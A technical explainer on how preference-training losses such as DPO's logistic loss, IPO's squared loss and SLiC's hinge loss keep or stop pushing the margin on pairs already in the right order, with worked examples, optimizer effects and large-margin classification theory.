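# Margin saturation in preference losses: how hard training pushes responses that are already preferred

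## What does a preference loss measure, and when is a response already preferred?

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between responses. This stage usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label may come from a human rater or another model. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and a loss function turns the size of that gain, called the margin, into a number to minimise.

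The common losses all reward increasing a negative margin, but they differ in how they treat a margin that is already clearly positive. Some reach their lowest value at a particular margin, and increasing the margin further does not reduce the loss. The logistic loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known of these methods, keeps falling as the margin grows, so training continues to push responses that the model already prefers. Margin saturation is the point at which that pushing stops, if it does.

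### From rewards to log-probabilities

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes a longer route. RLHF starts by fitting a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, to the labelled comparisons. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise

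average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

The reference model is the frozen starting model, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. It is the average, over responses drawn from the trained model, of the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the reference model's. The objective penalizes this divergence because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. The factor β sets the strength of the penalty.

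Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began from a known result, that this objective has an exact solution. Write p(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and q(y) for the reference model's. For any reward function, the best possible p is

p(y) = q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

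This is the reference distribution tilted towards high-reward responses, with Z there to make the probabilities sum to one. Z is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it hopelessly expensive to estimate. Solving for the reward, though, gives

r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + β log Z,

and here Z depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's and the Z terms cancel. What remains is a difference in reward made up entirely of log-probabilities, which anyone with the two models can compute. Rafailov and colleagues put that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and fitted the language model to the labels directly, as in ordinary supervised training. The language model thereby doubles as a reward model, with β log(p(y)/q(y)) as its implicit reward.

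Two quantities carry everything that follows. The log-ratio difference is

h = [log p(chosen) − log q(chosen)] − [log p(rejected) − log q(rejected)],

or how much more training has raised the chosen response than the rejected one. The margin is m = βh. Since the trained model normally starts out identical to the reference model, both quantities are zero for every pair at the first step, whatever the model thought of the two responses beforehand.

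DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds at the exact optimum, which real training does not reach. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) argue in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that the derivation also relies on unstated assumptions about how well the dataset covers the responses the trained model would give. They prefer to treat DPO and its relatives as minimising a loss on a fixed set of pairs. This view is more useful for comparing losses because it does not give the logistic function special status.

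### One margin, three losses

Predicting which of two responses a rater picked is a binary classification problem, for which statisticians have many losses. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore writes the whole family in one form, the average of f(m) over the preference pairs, where f is a convex function that slopes downwards at m = 0. The natural objective would be the number of pairs in the wrong order, but that count is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so f is used as a smoother substitute.

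The three most common choices of f are the logistic loss, used in DPO; the hinge loss, used in SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration); and the squared loss, used in IPO (identity preference optimization).

| Method | f(m) | Loss at m = 0 | at m = 1 | at m = 3 | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 | no finite margin |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 | every margin from 1 up |
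| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 | m = 1 only |

The hinge and squared losses share a target margin of 1. Beyond that target, the hinge loss stays flat while the squared loss rises again, so a pair at m = 3 has four times the loss of a pair on which training has had no effect (m = 0). The squared loss penalises an overshoot exactly as much as a shortfall of the same size, which descriptions of IPO sometimes obscure. For example, *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) describes IPO's loss as encouraging the margin to exceed a fixed target.

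Gaikwad's main result is relevant to whether the choice of f matters. Of the 33 preference methods the paper analyzes, 25 reduced to a standard algebraic form, and ten of those, including DPO, were the same objective in different notation. IPO and SLiC each had a different form from DPO's.

### A pair in the right order, with the wrong response on top

For example, suppose a prompt's chosen response has a log-probability of −125 under the reference model and −120 under the trained model, while its rejected response has −113 and −118. Training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and lowered the rejected one's by 5, so h = 10, and with β = 0.1 the margin is m = 1. At this margin, the hinge and squared losses are at their minimum, but the logistic loss is 0.31 and would fall further if the margin grew.

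Training software counts this pair as a success. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, defines a logged metric named "rewards/accuracies" as the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, meaning that m is above zero. But the rejected response is still more probable than the chosen one by a factor of e², or about 7. Under the reference model the factor was e¹², or about 160,000. The margin measures how much training has narrowed this gap, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remains. The two responses would be equally probable if h reached 12 and m reached 1.2, slightly past the point where the hinge and squared losses reach their minimum.

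In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish reward accuracy, the share of pairs for which m is positive, from ranking accuracy, the share in which the chosen response is the more probable one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, ranked 42% of the pairs in one validation set correctly, where perfect optimisation would have given a median of 99% across the values of β they tried. Length explains part of the shortfall, since chosen responses tend to be longer and a longer text has a lower total probability. Dividing each response's log-probability by its length raised the figure to only 54%.

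Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, because people sample from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference model, but they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Of the two, however, only m appears in the three losses. When a loss keeps pushing a response that is "already preferred", "preferred" therefore means preferred relative to the reference model.

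For DPO, the right size for m depends in principle on how many raters prefer the chosen response. Chen and colleagues show that if the dataset held the true share a of raters who do, perfect optimisation would end at m = log(a/(1 − a)) in the present notation. The right margin is therefore 1 for a pair on which 73% of raters prefer the chosen response. At about 77%, the optimum would also flip the ranking in the worked example. If every rater agrees, no finite margin is large enough. Every pair looks unanimous in a dataset with a single label per pair, and IPO's argument against DPO starts from this problem.

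### Conventions that move the target

A target of m = 1 corresponds to different values of h in different papers. In the general form of Tang and colleagues, the squared loss is lowest at h = 1/β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, puts the target at h = 1/(2β), writing τ where others write β. The factor of 1/2 appears because the paper counts each pair twice, once in its labelled order with a target of 1/β and once reversed with a target of zero, and the combined squared error is lowest midway between the two targets.

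With β = 0.1 the two targets are 10 and 5. The worked pair is exactly on the first target but at twice the second, so training under the second convention would narrow its margin. The two conventions describe the same method with β relabelled, since β = 0.1 in the general form equals β = 0.05 in the original. A comparison of DPO with IPO "at the same β" therefore depends on which convention is used. Agarwal and colleagues also use τ differently from Azar and colleagues, writing the squared loss as (h − τ)² so that τ is the target itself. A larger τ lets the model move further from the reference model in Agarwal's notation but keeps it closer in Azar's.

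SLiC differs from its textbook form by more than a factor of two. The loss in Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, is

max(0, δ − log p(chosen) + log p(rejected)) − λ log p(target text).

The original SLiC has no reference model, so its hinge acts on the raw log-probabilities. The extra supervised term, weighted by λ, keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy in memory. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1. The worked pair has a raw difference of −2, which is badly misordered by this measure and gives a hinge loss of 3, while the hinge on m gives the same pair a loss of zero.

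The hinge on m comes from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). They brought the reference model back so that the hinge would correspond to DPO as the support vector machine does to logistic regression. In their experiments, they dropped the supervised term because it did not significantly improve results. In later comparisons, including that of Tang and colleagues, "SLiC" generally refers to this version.

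Response length can also change the scale. Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of a response. A variant first divides each response's log-ratio by its length. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, this variant came from an ablation in the paper on SimPO, another preference method, and was later adopted in the Tülu 3 training recipe. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses it, training an OLMo 2 model with β = 5. Although this β is fifty times larger than 0.1, it can give a smaller margin. If both responses in the worked pair ran to 100 tokens, the length-normalised margin would be 5 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5, half of what the standard formula gives.

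### Saturation and overoptimization

In this report, a saturating loss is one that reaches its minimum at a finite margin. The hinge and squared losses are saturating, and the logistic loss is not. An engineer watching a DPO run might reasonably use the word differently, saying that the loss has saturated when its gradient is almost zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that this gradient carries a weight that is large when the implicit reward puts the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin grows. The gradient still pushes in the same direction when it is small, and it doesn't reach zero at any finite margin. Azar and colleagues use "saturate" for a response whose probability has climbed as high as it can go.

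Endless pushing risks overoptimization, where further training improves the training objective while the true quality of the responses falls. The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied it in RLHF with a synthetic stand-in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

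DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, so the definition of overoptimization needs some adapting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the model's outputs to the dataset's own responses. Overoptimization occurs when this quality rises and then falls as the model's KL divergence from the reference model grows. A growing margin improves the DPO objective, so it counts as overoptimization only if quality also falls.

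Hugging Face's trainer still uses the logistic loss by default and offers the hinge and squared losses as options. Open training recipes often place DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) does so for its instruction-following model, and *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) follows the same order with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Where a program can check the answer, developers may leave out preference losses. Mellum 2 went straight from supervised training to reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this avoided the need for a learned reward model whose noise could overwhelm the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, also notes that reasoning and agent projects with verifiable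 rewards often skip preference tuning.

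## How hard does each loss push a pair that is already in the right order?

The push of a loss is minus its slope with respect to the margin m, because gradient descent uses only the slope. A positive push widens the margin, a push of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative push narrows it. How much the losses differ in training depends on their formulas, the optimizer, β and the other pairs in the dataset.

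### The push at each margin

The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), has a push of 1/(1 + e^m), or σ(−m). This is the probability of the opposite label under the Bradley–Terry model, computed from the implicit reward. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the same expression, which gives every pair a weight of 1/2 at the first step. The hinge loss has a push of 1 below its target and 0 above it. The squared loss has a push of 2(1 − m), which falls linearly and crosses zero at the target.

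Tang and colleagues add three losses from the classification literature that had no counterpart in preference training at the time. The truncated squared loss, max(0, 1 − m)², equals the squared loss up to the target and is flat beyond it. The exponential loss, e^(−m), comes from the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. The Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^m)², is robust to outliers because its push also fades on pairs that are badly in the wrong order.

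| Loss | Push | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| Savage | 2e^m/(1 + e^m)³ | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.025 | 0.00009 | 0.000000004 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1, then 0 | 1 | drops to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated squared | 2 max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
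| Squared (IPO) | 2(1 − m) | 2 | 0 | −2 | −8 | −18 |

As the margin grows, the push from the logistic, exponential and Savage losses shrinks toward zero without reaching it. The hinge and truncated squared losses stop pushing once the margin reaches their threshold, and the squared loss pushes the margin back down once it passes the target. Adding an offset inside the logistic loss would shift the values in its row to the right, but none would become zero.

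The size of each pair's push matters as well as its sign, because a training step averages over many pairs. Under the logistic loss, it takes about 75 pairs at m = 5, or about 11,000 at m = 10, to push as hard as one untrained pair, so pairs that DPO has already learned contribute almost nothing to the average. Under the squared loss, a pair at m = 5 pulls back four times as hard as an untrained pair pushes forward, so a few large overshoots can dominate a batch.

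### How far a single pair gets

Suppose one pair has the model to itself, and its margin rises from zero at a rate equal to the push. For the logistic loss, dm/dt = 1/(1 + e^m). Rearranging this to (1 + e^m) dm = dt and integrating gives

t = m + e^m − 1.

The margin reaches 1 at t = 2.7, 2 at t = 8.4, 5 at t = 152 and 10 at about t = 22,000. At large margins, each further unit takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Under the Savage loss the margin grows even more slowly, taking about 5,700 units of time to reach 5 and 120 million to reach 10.

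The hinge loss increases the margin m at a constant rate and reaches its target at t = 1. Under the squared loss, m = 1 − e^(−2t), which reaches 0.99 at t = 2.3. The margin under the logistic loss is 0.88 by then, so a run of that length would hardly distinguish the three losses. The logistic loss never stops increasing the margin, but the growth in this model is logarithmic, so extending a run from t = 150 to t = 1,500 adds only 2.3.

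In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) derived the same laws for DPO and IPO, then tracked h in real training. (They call DPO's weighting "saturating" because it fades and IPO's "non-saturating"; this report uses the terms the other way round.) They trained Qwen3-8B at β = 0.1 on 500 maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and set IPO's target at h = 5. After 2,000 steps, h was 1,540 under DPO, while under IPO it oscillated around 5. The same contrast appeared on six other models, where h finished between 204 and 629 under DPO and between 0.5 and 7.2 under IPO.

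That growth was much faster than the one-pair law predicts. At β = 0.1, h = 1,540 means m = 154, which the law would reach only after about 10^67 units of time. Xu and colleagues fit a smaller effective β to their runs, about β/4.4 in this setting, but the resulting margin of 35 would still take about 10^15 units. Repetition of a small dataset does not explain the speed either, since roughly one pass through 11,600 maths pairs brought h to 465. After 1,000 steps, h ranged from 152 to 2,219 across random seeds, compared with 4.9 to 7.1 for IPO.

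The optimizer is the most likely cause. Xu and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient sizes. If the push on every pair shrinks together, both the gradient and this average shrink, so the steps stay about as large as before. By their account, Adam changes how fast the margin grows per training step, but not whether it is bounded. In a short DPO run, the margin can therefore practically stop growing under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no such division, but keep growing under AdamW.

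### Pairs that share parameters

The one-pair model leaves out the rest of the dataset. All pairs share the model's parameters, so a step that widens one margin moves others too. To first order, the change in pair k's margin is proportional to the average, over the pairs i in the batch, of

push on pair i × K(k, i),

where K(k, i) is the dot product of the two margins' gradients. It is large and positive when the same change in parameters widens both margins. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) reaches a similar result in its own analysis of DPO, where pairs with highly correlated embeddings have a large influence on each other's margins.

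A pair's margin can therefore keep changing after the loss stops pushing on that pair. For example, a model might have a single parameter θ, such as its tendency to answer politely. Pair A contrasts a polite answer with a rude one, and its margin is 2θ. The answers in pair B differ only slightly in politeness, and its margin is θ/2. Under the hinge loss, A reaches its target margin of 1 at θ = 0.5 and stops pushing. B's margin is then only 0.25, so B keeps pushing until θ = 2, when A's margin is 4. The truncated squared loss ends in the same place. Under the squared loss, A pushes θ back down once its margin exceeds 1, and θ settles at 0.59, where A's margin is 1.18 and B's is only 0.29.

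A saturating loss limits the push on each pair but not the margin itself. The squared loss comes closest to limiting the margin, but it leaves weaker pairs short of the target. This may partly explain why IPO overshot some targets and undershot others in experiments by Xu and colleagues. Targets of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5 produced margins of 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9, respectively. They attributed the shortfall at 50 to the limited number of steps and the excess at 2.5 to measurement noise.

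Late in training under the logistic loss, most of the gradient comes from pairs with small margins, because the gradients from the other pairs have shrunk. From then on, an easy pair's margin changes largely as a side effect of training on harder pairs. Where K is negative, progress on a hard pair narrows the easy pair's margin. In one standard DPO run, Xu and colleagues saw 4 of 50 tracked pairs rise above h = 100 and later fall back below it. The logistic push grows again as a margin shrinks, which limits the fall.

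### β changes the speed as well as the scale

β is usually described as tying the model to the reference, with a smaller β permitting more movement, but it also affects how fast training moves. By the chain rule, the push on h is β times the push on m, or βσ(−βh) for the logistic loss. At the first step this equals β/2, so halving β halves the gradient.

Kruzhilov (2026) confirmed this on real models in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. The initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. Under SGD, the time a given training run covers in the one-pair model is proportional to β², because the gradient contributes one factor of β and converting h to m contributes another. Kruzhilov's rough estimate of how strongly the parameters affect h implies that a six-epoch run lasts about 6 units of time at β = 0.01 and about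 570 at β = 0.1.

To find where such a run ends, Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops moving once the push on h falls below a tolerance τ. The tolerance lumps together gradient noise, the decay of the learning rate and the finite length of the run, and it is unrelated to the τ in IPO. Setting βσ(−βh) = τ and solving for h gives the stopping value

h* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

This holds for β above 2τ. At or below 2τ, the push is within the tolerance from the start, so training never moves the pair. Under the same rule, training with the squared loss stops at m = 1 − τ/(2β). With τ = 0.01, the two losses compare as follows.

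| β | Logistic: final h | Logistic: final m | Squared: final h | Squared: final m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 1.4 | 18 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.99 |

As β increases, the logistic loss's final h rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ (0.046 here) and then falls. Below the peak, the updates are too weak to move the pair far. Above it, the final m grows only logarithmically with β, so dividing m by β gives a smaller h. In the top row, the squared loss moves the pair further than the logistic loss, even though only the squared loss saturates, because the logistic push starts at a quarter of the size and falls below the tolerance first.

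Kruzhilov tested the formula by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SGD on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, at 14 values of β. The table shows results for five of these values, averaged over 1,920 validation pairs, alongside the formula's predictions using the fitted tolerance of τ = 0.00064.

| β | Predicted h* | Mean h | Mean m | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
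| 0.0025 | 429 | 152 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 269 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 63 | 22 | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 3.7 | 0.01 |

The predicted curve has the right shape, with little movement at very small β, a peak near 0.0025 and a long decline. The KL divergence rises and falls with h. But the predicted curve is too high, and Kruzhilov has to multiply it by about 0.35 to fit the means. Even then, the ratio of measured to predicted values rises from about 0.27 in the middle of the range to 0.59 at β = 0.3. Reading τ from the position of the peak gives 0.00060, close to the fitted value, but both figures come from the same runs, so Kruzhilov treats the agreement as a check on internal consistency, not an independent test.

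Kruzhilov describes h* as a ceiling for one idealised pair, so we shouldn't expect an average over a skewed population to match it. At β = 0.0025, the predicted ceiling was 429, but the top 5% of validation pairs had h above about 708, as we would expect if training on one pair also raises h for others. There was also a little movement where the formula predicts none, with a mean h of 16 instead of zero. The formula is a good guide to which β moves the model furthest under SGD, but it doesn't predict how far any given pair will move.

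The means also show that these runs used little of the logistic loss's tail. At β = 0.01 and below, the average pair finished below m = 1, where a hinge loss would still have pushed at full strength. The logistic loss's weakening push had in effect stopped DPO earlier than a saturating loss would have.

Adam removes most of the effect on speed because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels the constant factor β. The factor remains only when gradients are so small that the safety constant in the denominator dominates. Kruzhilov estimates that this happened at β of about 10^−5 or less in two runs, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Without the extra factor, the stopping rule becomes σ(−βh) = τ, and its solution h* shrinks steadily as β grows, in line with the usual account.

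For IPO, the effect of β on training speed depends on which form of the loss is used. With a target of h = 10, the general form is (0.1h − 1)² and the original form is (h − 10)². The original pushes 100 times as hard at h = 0. Lowering β weakens the initial push on h in the general form and strengthens it in the original. Switching between the two forms under SGD therefore requires changing the learning rate as well as β.

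The value of the DPO loss also can't be used to tell how far h has gone, because the loss depends only on the product βh. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, one with twice the β and half the learning rate of the other. From the first epoch on, their validation losses differed by at most about 0.005, yet the model with the smaller β had roughly three to four times the KL divergence of the other. It also did worse on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses, with a length-controlled win rate of 49%, compared with 62% for the other model.

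### Near m = 0, the smooth losses look alike

Early in training, or throughout a gentle run, most margins are small. Tang and colleagues use this to compare losses through a second-order expansion:

f(m) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)m + ½f″(0)m².

Near a margin of m = 0, a smooth loss is approximately a constant plus a linear term and a quadratic term. The linear term rewards a wider margin, and the quadratic term penalises any departure from the reference model on the responses in the dataset. If the loss has positive curvature at zero, this approximation is a parabola with a minimum, so the loss behaves like a squared loss whose target is that minimum. For the logistic loss, the expansion is 0.69 − m/2 + m²/8, which is lowest at m = 2.

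The general rule is that a loss used with β acts near zero like the squared loss with

β′ = β × f″(0)/|f′(0)|.

The ratio is 1/2 for the logistic and Savage losses, and 1 for the exponential and truncated squared losses. DPO at β = 0.1 therefore starts out like IPO at β = 0.05 in the general form, with a target of h = 20. At the same nominal β, IPO's target is half that needed to match DPO's early behaviour. Under SGD, the matched IPO run also needs half the learning rate, because the squared loss is twice as steep.

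The rule is not useful for the hinge loss, whose second derivative at zero is zero. It gives β′ = 0, which means no restraint, although the hinge loss stops pushing at m = 1. Even for smooth losses, the match is close only near m = 0. The parabola that approximates the logistic loss has a push of (2 − m)/4. At m = 1 this is 0.25, close to the true 0.27. At m = 2 it is zero, while the true push is 0.12, and at m = 5 it is −0.75, while the true push is still slightly positive.

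In Kruzhilov's run at β = 0.01, the mean margin was 0.75, which is within the range where the match is good, so for a pair with the average margin DPO was close to IPO with half the β. The top 5% of pairs had margins above 3.2, where the two losses push in opposite directions. The rule also predicts that the exponential loss should work best at the same β as the squared loss, but in Tang and colleagues' experiments the exponential and logistic losses both did best at about ten times that β. Even when losses are matched at the start of training, β therefore still needs to be tuned separately for each one.

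## What does large-margin theory say about pushing further?

An old argument in classification supports pushing examples that a model already gets right. Classifiers that separate their training examples by a wide margin tend to make fewer mistakes on new ones, and because the logistic loss never stops pushing, it steers a linear classifier towards the widest margin available. This argument carries over only partly to preference training, because it assumes that the overall size of the margins doesn't matter, and in preference training it does.

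### Why a wide margin helps a classifier

A linear classifier scores an example with features x as w·x, where w is a vector of weights, and predicts a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of the score. The example's margin is its score times its true label, so a positive margin again means a correct answer. With enough features, many weight vectors classify every training example correctly, so training error can't show which will do best on new examples.

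The support vector machine in Cortes and Vapnik's *Support-Vector Networks* (1995) requires every margin to be at least 1 and, subject to that, makes the weight vector w as short as possible. An example's distance from the decision boundary, called its geometric margin, is its margin divided by the length of w. The shortest w that meets the requirement therefore puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. These examples, called support vectors, alone determine where the boundary lies.

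When a maximum-margin boundary separates the training data without error, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This bound does not include the number of features. Cortes and Vapnik report a ratio as low as 0.03 on a real problem, with a boundary in a space of a billion dimensions. When no boundary separates the data, they let examples fall short of the required margin but penalize the shortfall. The standard form of this penalty is now the hinge loss.

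Another standard bound contains the margin itself. If no feature vector is longer than R and the weights have length at most W, then with high probability

error rate on new examples ≤ share of the n training examples with margin below c + 2RW/(c√n) + a small sampling term.

Suppose R = 1 and every training example lies at least 0.1 from the boundary, so that c/W = 0.1. The middle term is then 0.2 with 10,000 examples and 0.02 with a million. Doubling w doubles both every margin and W, so the bound doesn't change, and only a change in the direction of w can improve it.

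### What continued training does on separable data

When some weight vector w classifies every training example correctly, no finite w minimizes the logistic loss, because scaling that w up always lowers the loss. The weights keep growing throughout training, and the direction in which they grow determines how the model classifies new examples.

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, added a penalty on the length of w and let the penalty shrink to zero. They proved that the solution turns towards the maximum-margin direction for any non-increasing loss f if, for some margin T (possibly infinite), the ratio f(m(1 − ε))/f(m) goes to infinity as m rises to T for every ε > 0. Near T, an example with a slightly smaller margin than the rest accounts for almost all of the loss, so the best solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

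The hinge and truncated squared losses meet the condition at T = 1, and the logistic and exponential losses meet it at infinity, so all four lead to the same direction. The hinge loss reaches that direction with finite weights and a smallest margin of exactly 1, while the logistic loss only approaches it as the weights go to infinity. IPO's squared loss rises again beyond its target, so the theorem does not cover it.

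Plain gradient descent on the logistic loss finds the same direction with no penalty at all. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the support vector machine's solution and the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. Late in training, as before, the examples with the smallest margins supply nearly all of the gradient, so the weights grow along a combination of those examples. The turn is slow. The distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t.

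An example with two data points shows both effects. Both points have the label +1, and their features are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so their margins are 2w₁ and w₂. The support vector machine's solution is w = (0.5, 1), which puts both points 0.89 from the boundary. Under the logistic loss, each margin follows the one-pair law from the previous section, except that the first moves four times as fast.

| Time t | Weights | Length of w | Smaller geometric margin | Total loss |
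|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | along (2, 1) | near 0 | 0.45 | 1.39 |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.44) | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 10 | (1.81, 2.18) | 2.8 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | (4.15, 6.90) | 8.1 | 0.86 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000,000 | (7.60, 13.8) | 15.8 | 0.88 | 0.0000013 |

The classifier labels both points correctly from the first step, but its boundary keeps improving long afterwards. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of a thousand, the norm of the weight vector almost doubles, and the smaller geometric margin increases by only 0.02.

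The hinge loss, starting from zero, reaches (0.5, 1) at t = 1 and stops there with the best possible boundary. But from (1, 1) the margins are already 2 and 1, so the hinge loss never pushes, and the smaller geometric margin stays at 0.71. As Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, gradient descent on the hinge loss generally ends at a finite solution that depends on where it started, unless a penalty on the weights helps choose between solutions. Stopping early can therefore leave a classifier with a smaller geometric margin than it could have reached.

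The squared loss has a different problem because it penalizes margins above the target. From either starting point it reaches (0.5, 1), but only because both examples are support vectors. If a third example is added at (2, 2), which this solution already classifies with a margin of 3, the squared loss moves the weights to (0.33, 0.33) to reduce that margin. The smaller geometric margin falls to 0.71, although the new example was never close to the boundary.

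These results support training longer with the logistic loss, but they come from linear models trained by plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimizers such as Adam lead the weights to different directions. It is also unclear how much the last part of the weights' turn toward the maximum-margin direction improves predictions. Rosset and colleagues observe that statistical intuition and some experiments suggest classifiers with a stronger penalty on the weights predict better, although maximum-margin models often predict reasonably well.

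### Scale is harmless in a classifier but not in a language model

A classifier's prediction is the sign of its score, so doubling w changes no prediction. The growth in the table is harmless for that reason. (It does make the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes, which is why Soudry and colleagues find that validation loss can rise while the boundary improves.)

DPO also trains a classifier, in that the sign of m predicts the label. But people use the resulting model to write responses, and the size of m partly determines those responses. Since h = m/β is a change in log-odds, training multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e^h. If the second point in the table were a preference pair trained at β = 0.1, h would rise from 69 to 138 between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000. The multiplier on the odds would rise from about 10^30 to 10^60, while the predicted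 label would stay the same.

The formula for the best policy in the first section shows what scale means for the model as a whole. Multiply every implicit reward by a factor s, and the model becomes

p(y) = q(y) · e^(s·r(y)/β) / Z,

which is the optimal policy for the original reward with β/s in place of β. Doubling the scale of the rewards therefore has the same effect as halving the strength of the KL penalty. Continued training on the logistic loss may still turn the model in a better direction, which would help it order pairs that it has not seen. But the turn comes with growth in scale, and here the growth moves the model away from the reference.

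The sign of m is also less informative here than the sign of a classifier's score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that as β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, g_ref − g), where g = log p(chosen) − log p(rejected) and g_ref is the same gap under the reference model. The gap is positive when a model favours the chosen response. This hinge loss reaches zero once g reaches g_ref, which is negative whenever the reference model favours the rejected response. In the worked pair from the first section, g_ref is −12 and the trained model's gap is −2, so the trained model is already past the threshold even though it still favours the rejected response.

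Yang and colleagues argue that training can get stuck in this region because the push fades before g reaches zero. How serious this is depends on β. In the worked pair, m is 12β when the gap closes, so the push there is 0.23 for β = 0.1, almost half its starting value, but only 0.000006 for β = 1. At typical values of β, a fading push alone would not keep this pair in the wrong order.

### Does a low loss guarantee the right order?

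Some theorists worry that standard preference losses demand too little margin. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) treat the loss as a substitute for ranking error, the share of pairs on which the score difference has the wrong sign. For DPO the score difference is h, so ranking error is one minus the reward accuracy defined earlier. They prove that a neural network can have a loss close to the lowest its architecture can reach without having a ranking error close to the lowest.

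A small excess loss can't guarantee a small ranking error, and a single pair is enough to prove it. Suppose two responses are so similar that no parameter setting gives them a margin beyond ±0.01. The best achievable logistic loss on this pair is 0.688. A model with a margin of −0.01 ranks the pair incorrectly, yet its loss is 0.698, only 0.01 above the best. Because a network's output varies continuously with its input, there are pairs for which this difference is arbitrarily small.

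Mohri and Zhong make a stronger claim in their abstract, that driving the loss to zero can leave ranking error arbitrarily high. The theorem doesn't support this, because the loss in its example never falls below 0.688. Any pair in the wrong order has a logistic loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, so the ranking error is at most the average loss divided by 0.693. An average loss of 0.1 means that at most 14% of the pairs are in the wrong order. The theorem does show that the loss is a poor guide to ranking error on pairs that the model can hardly tell apart.

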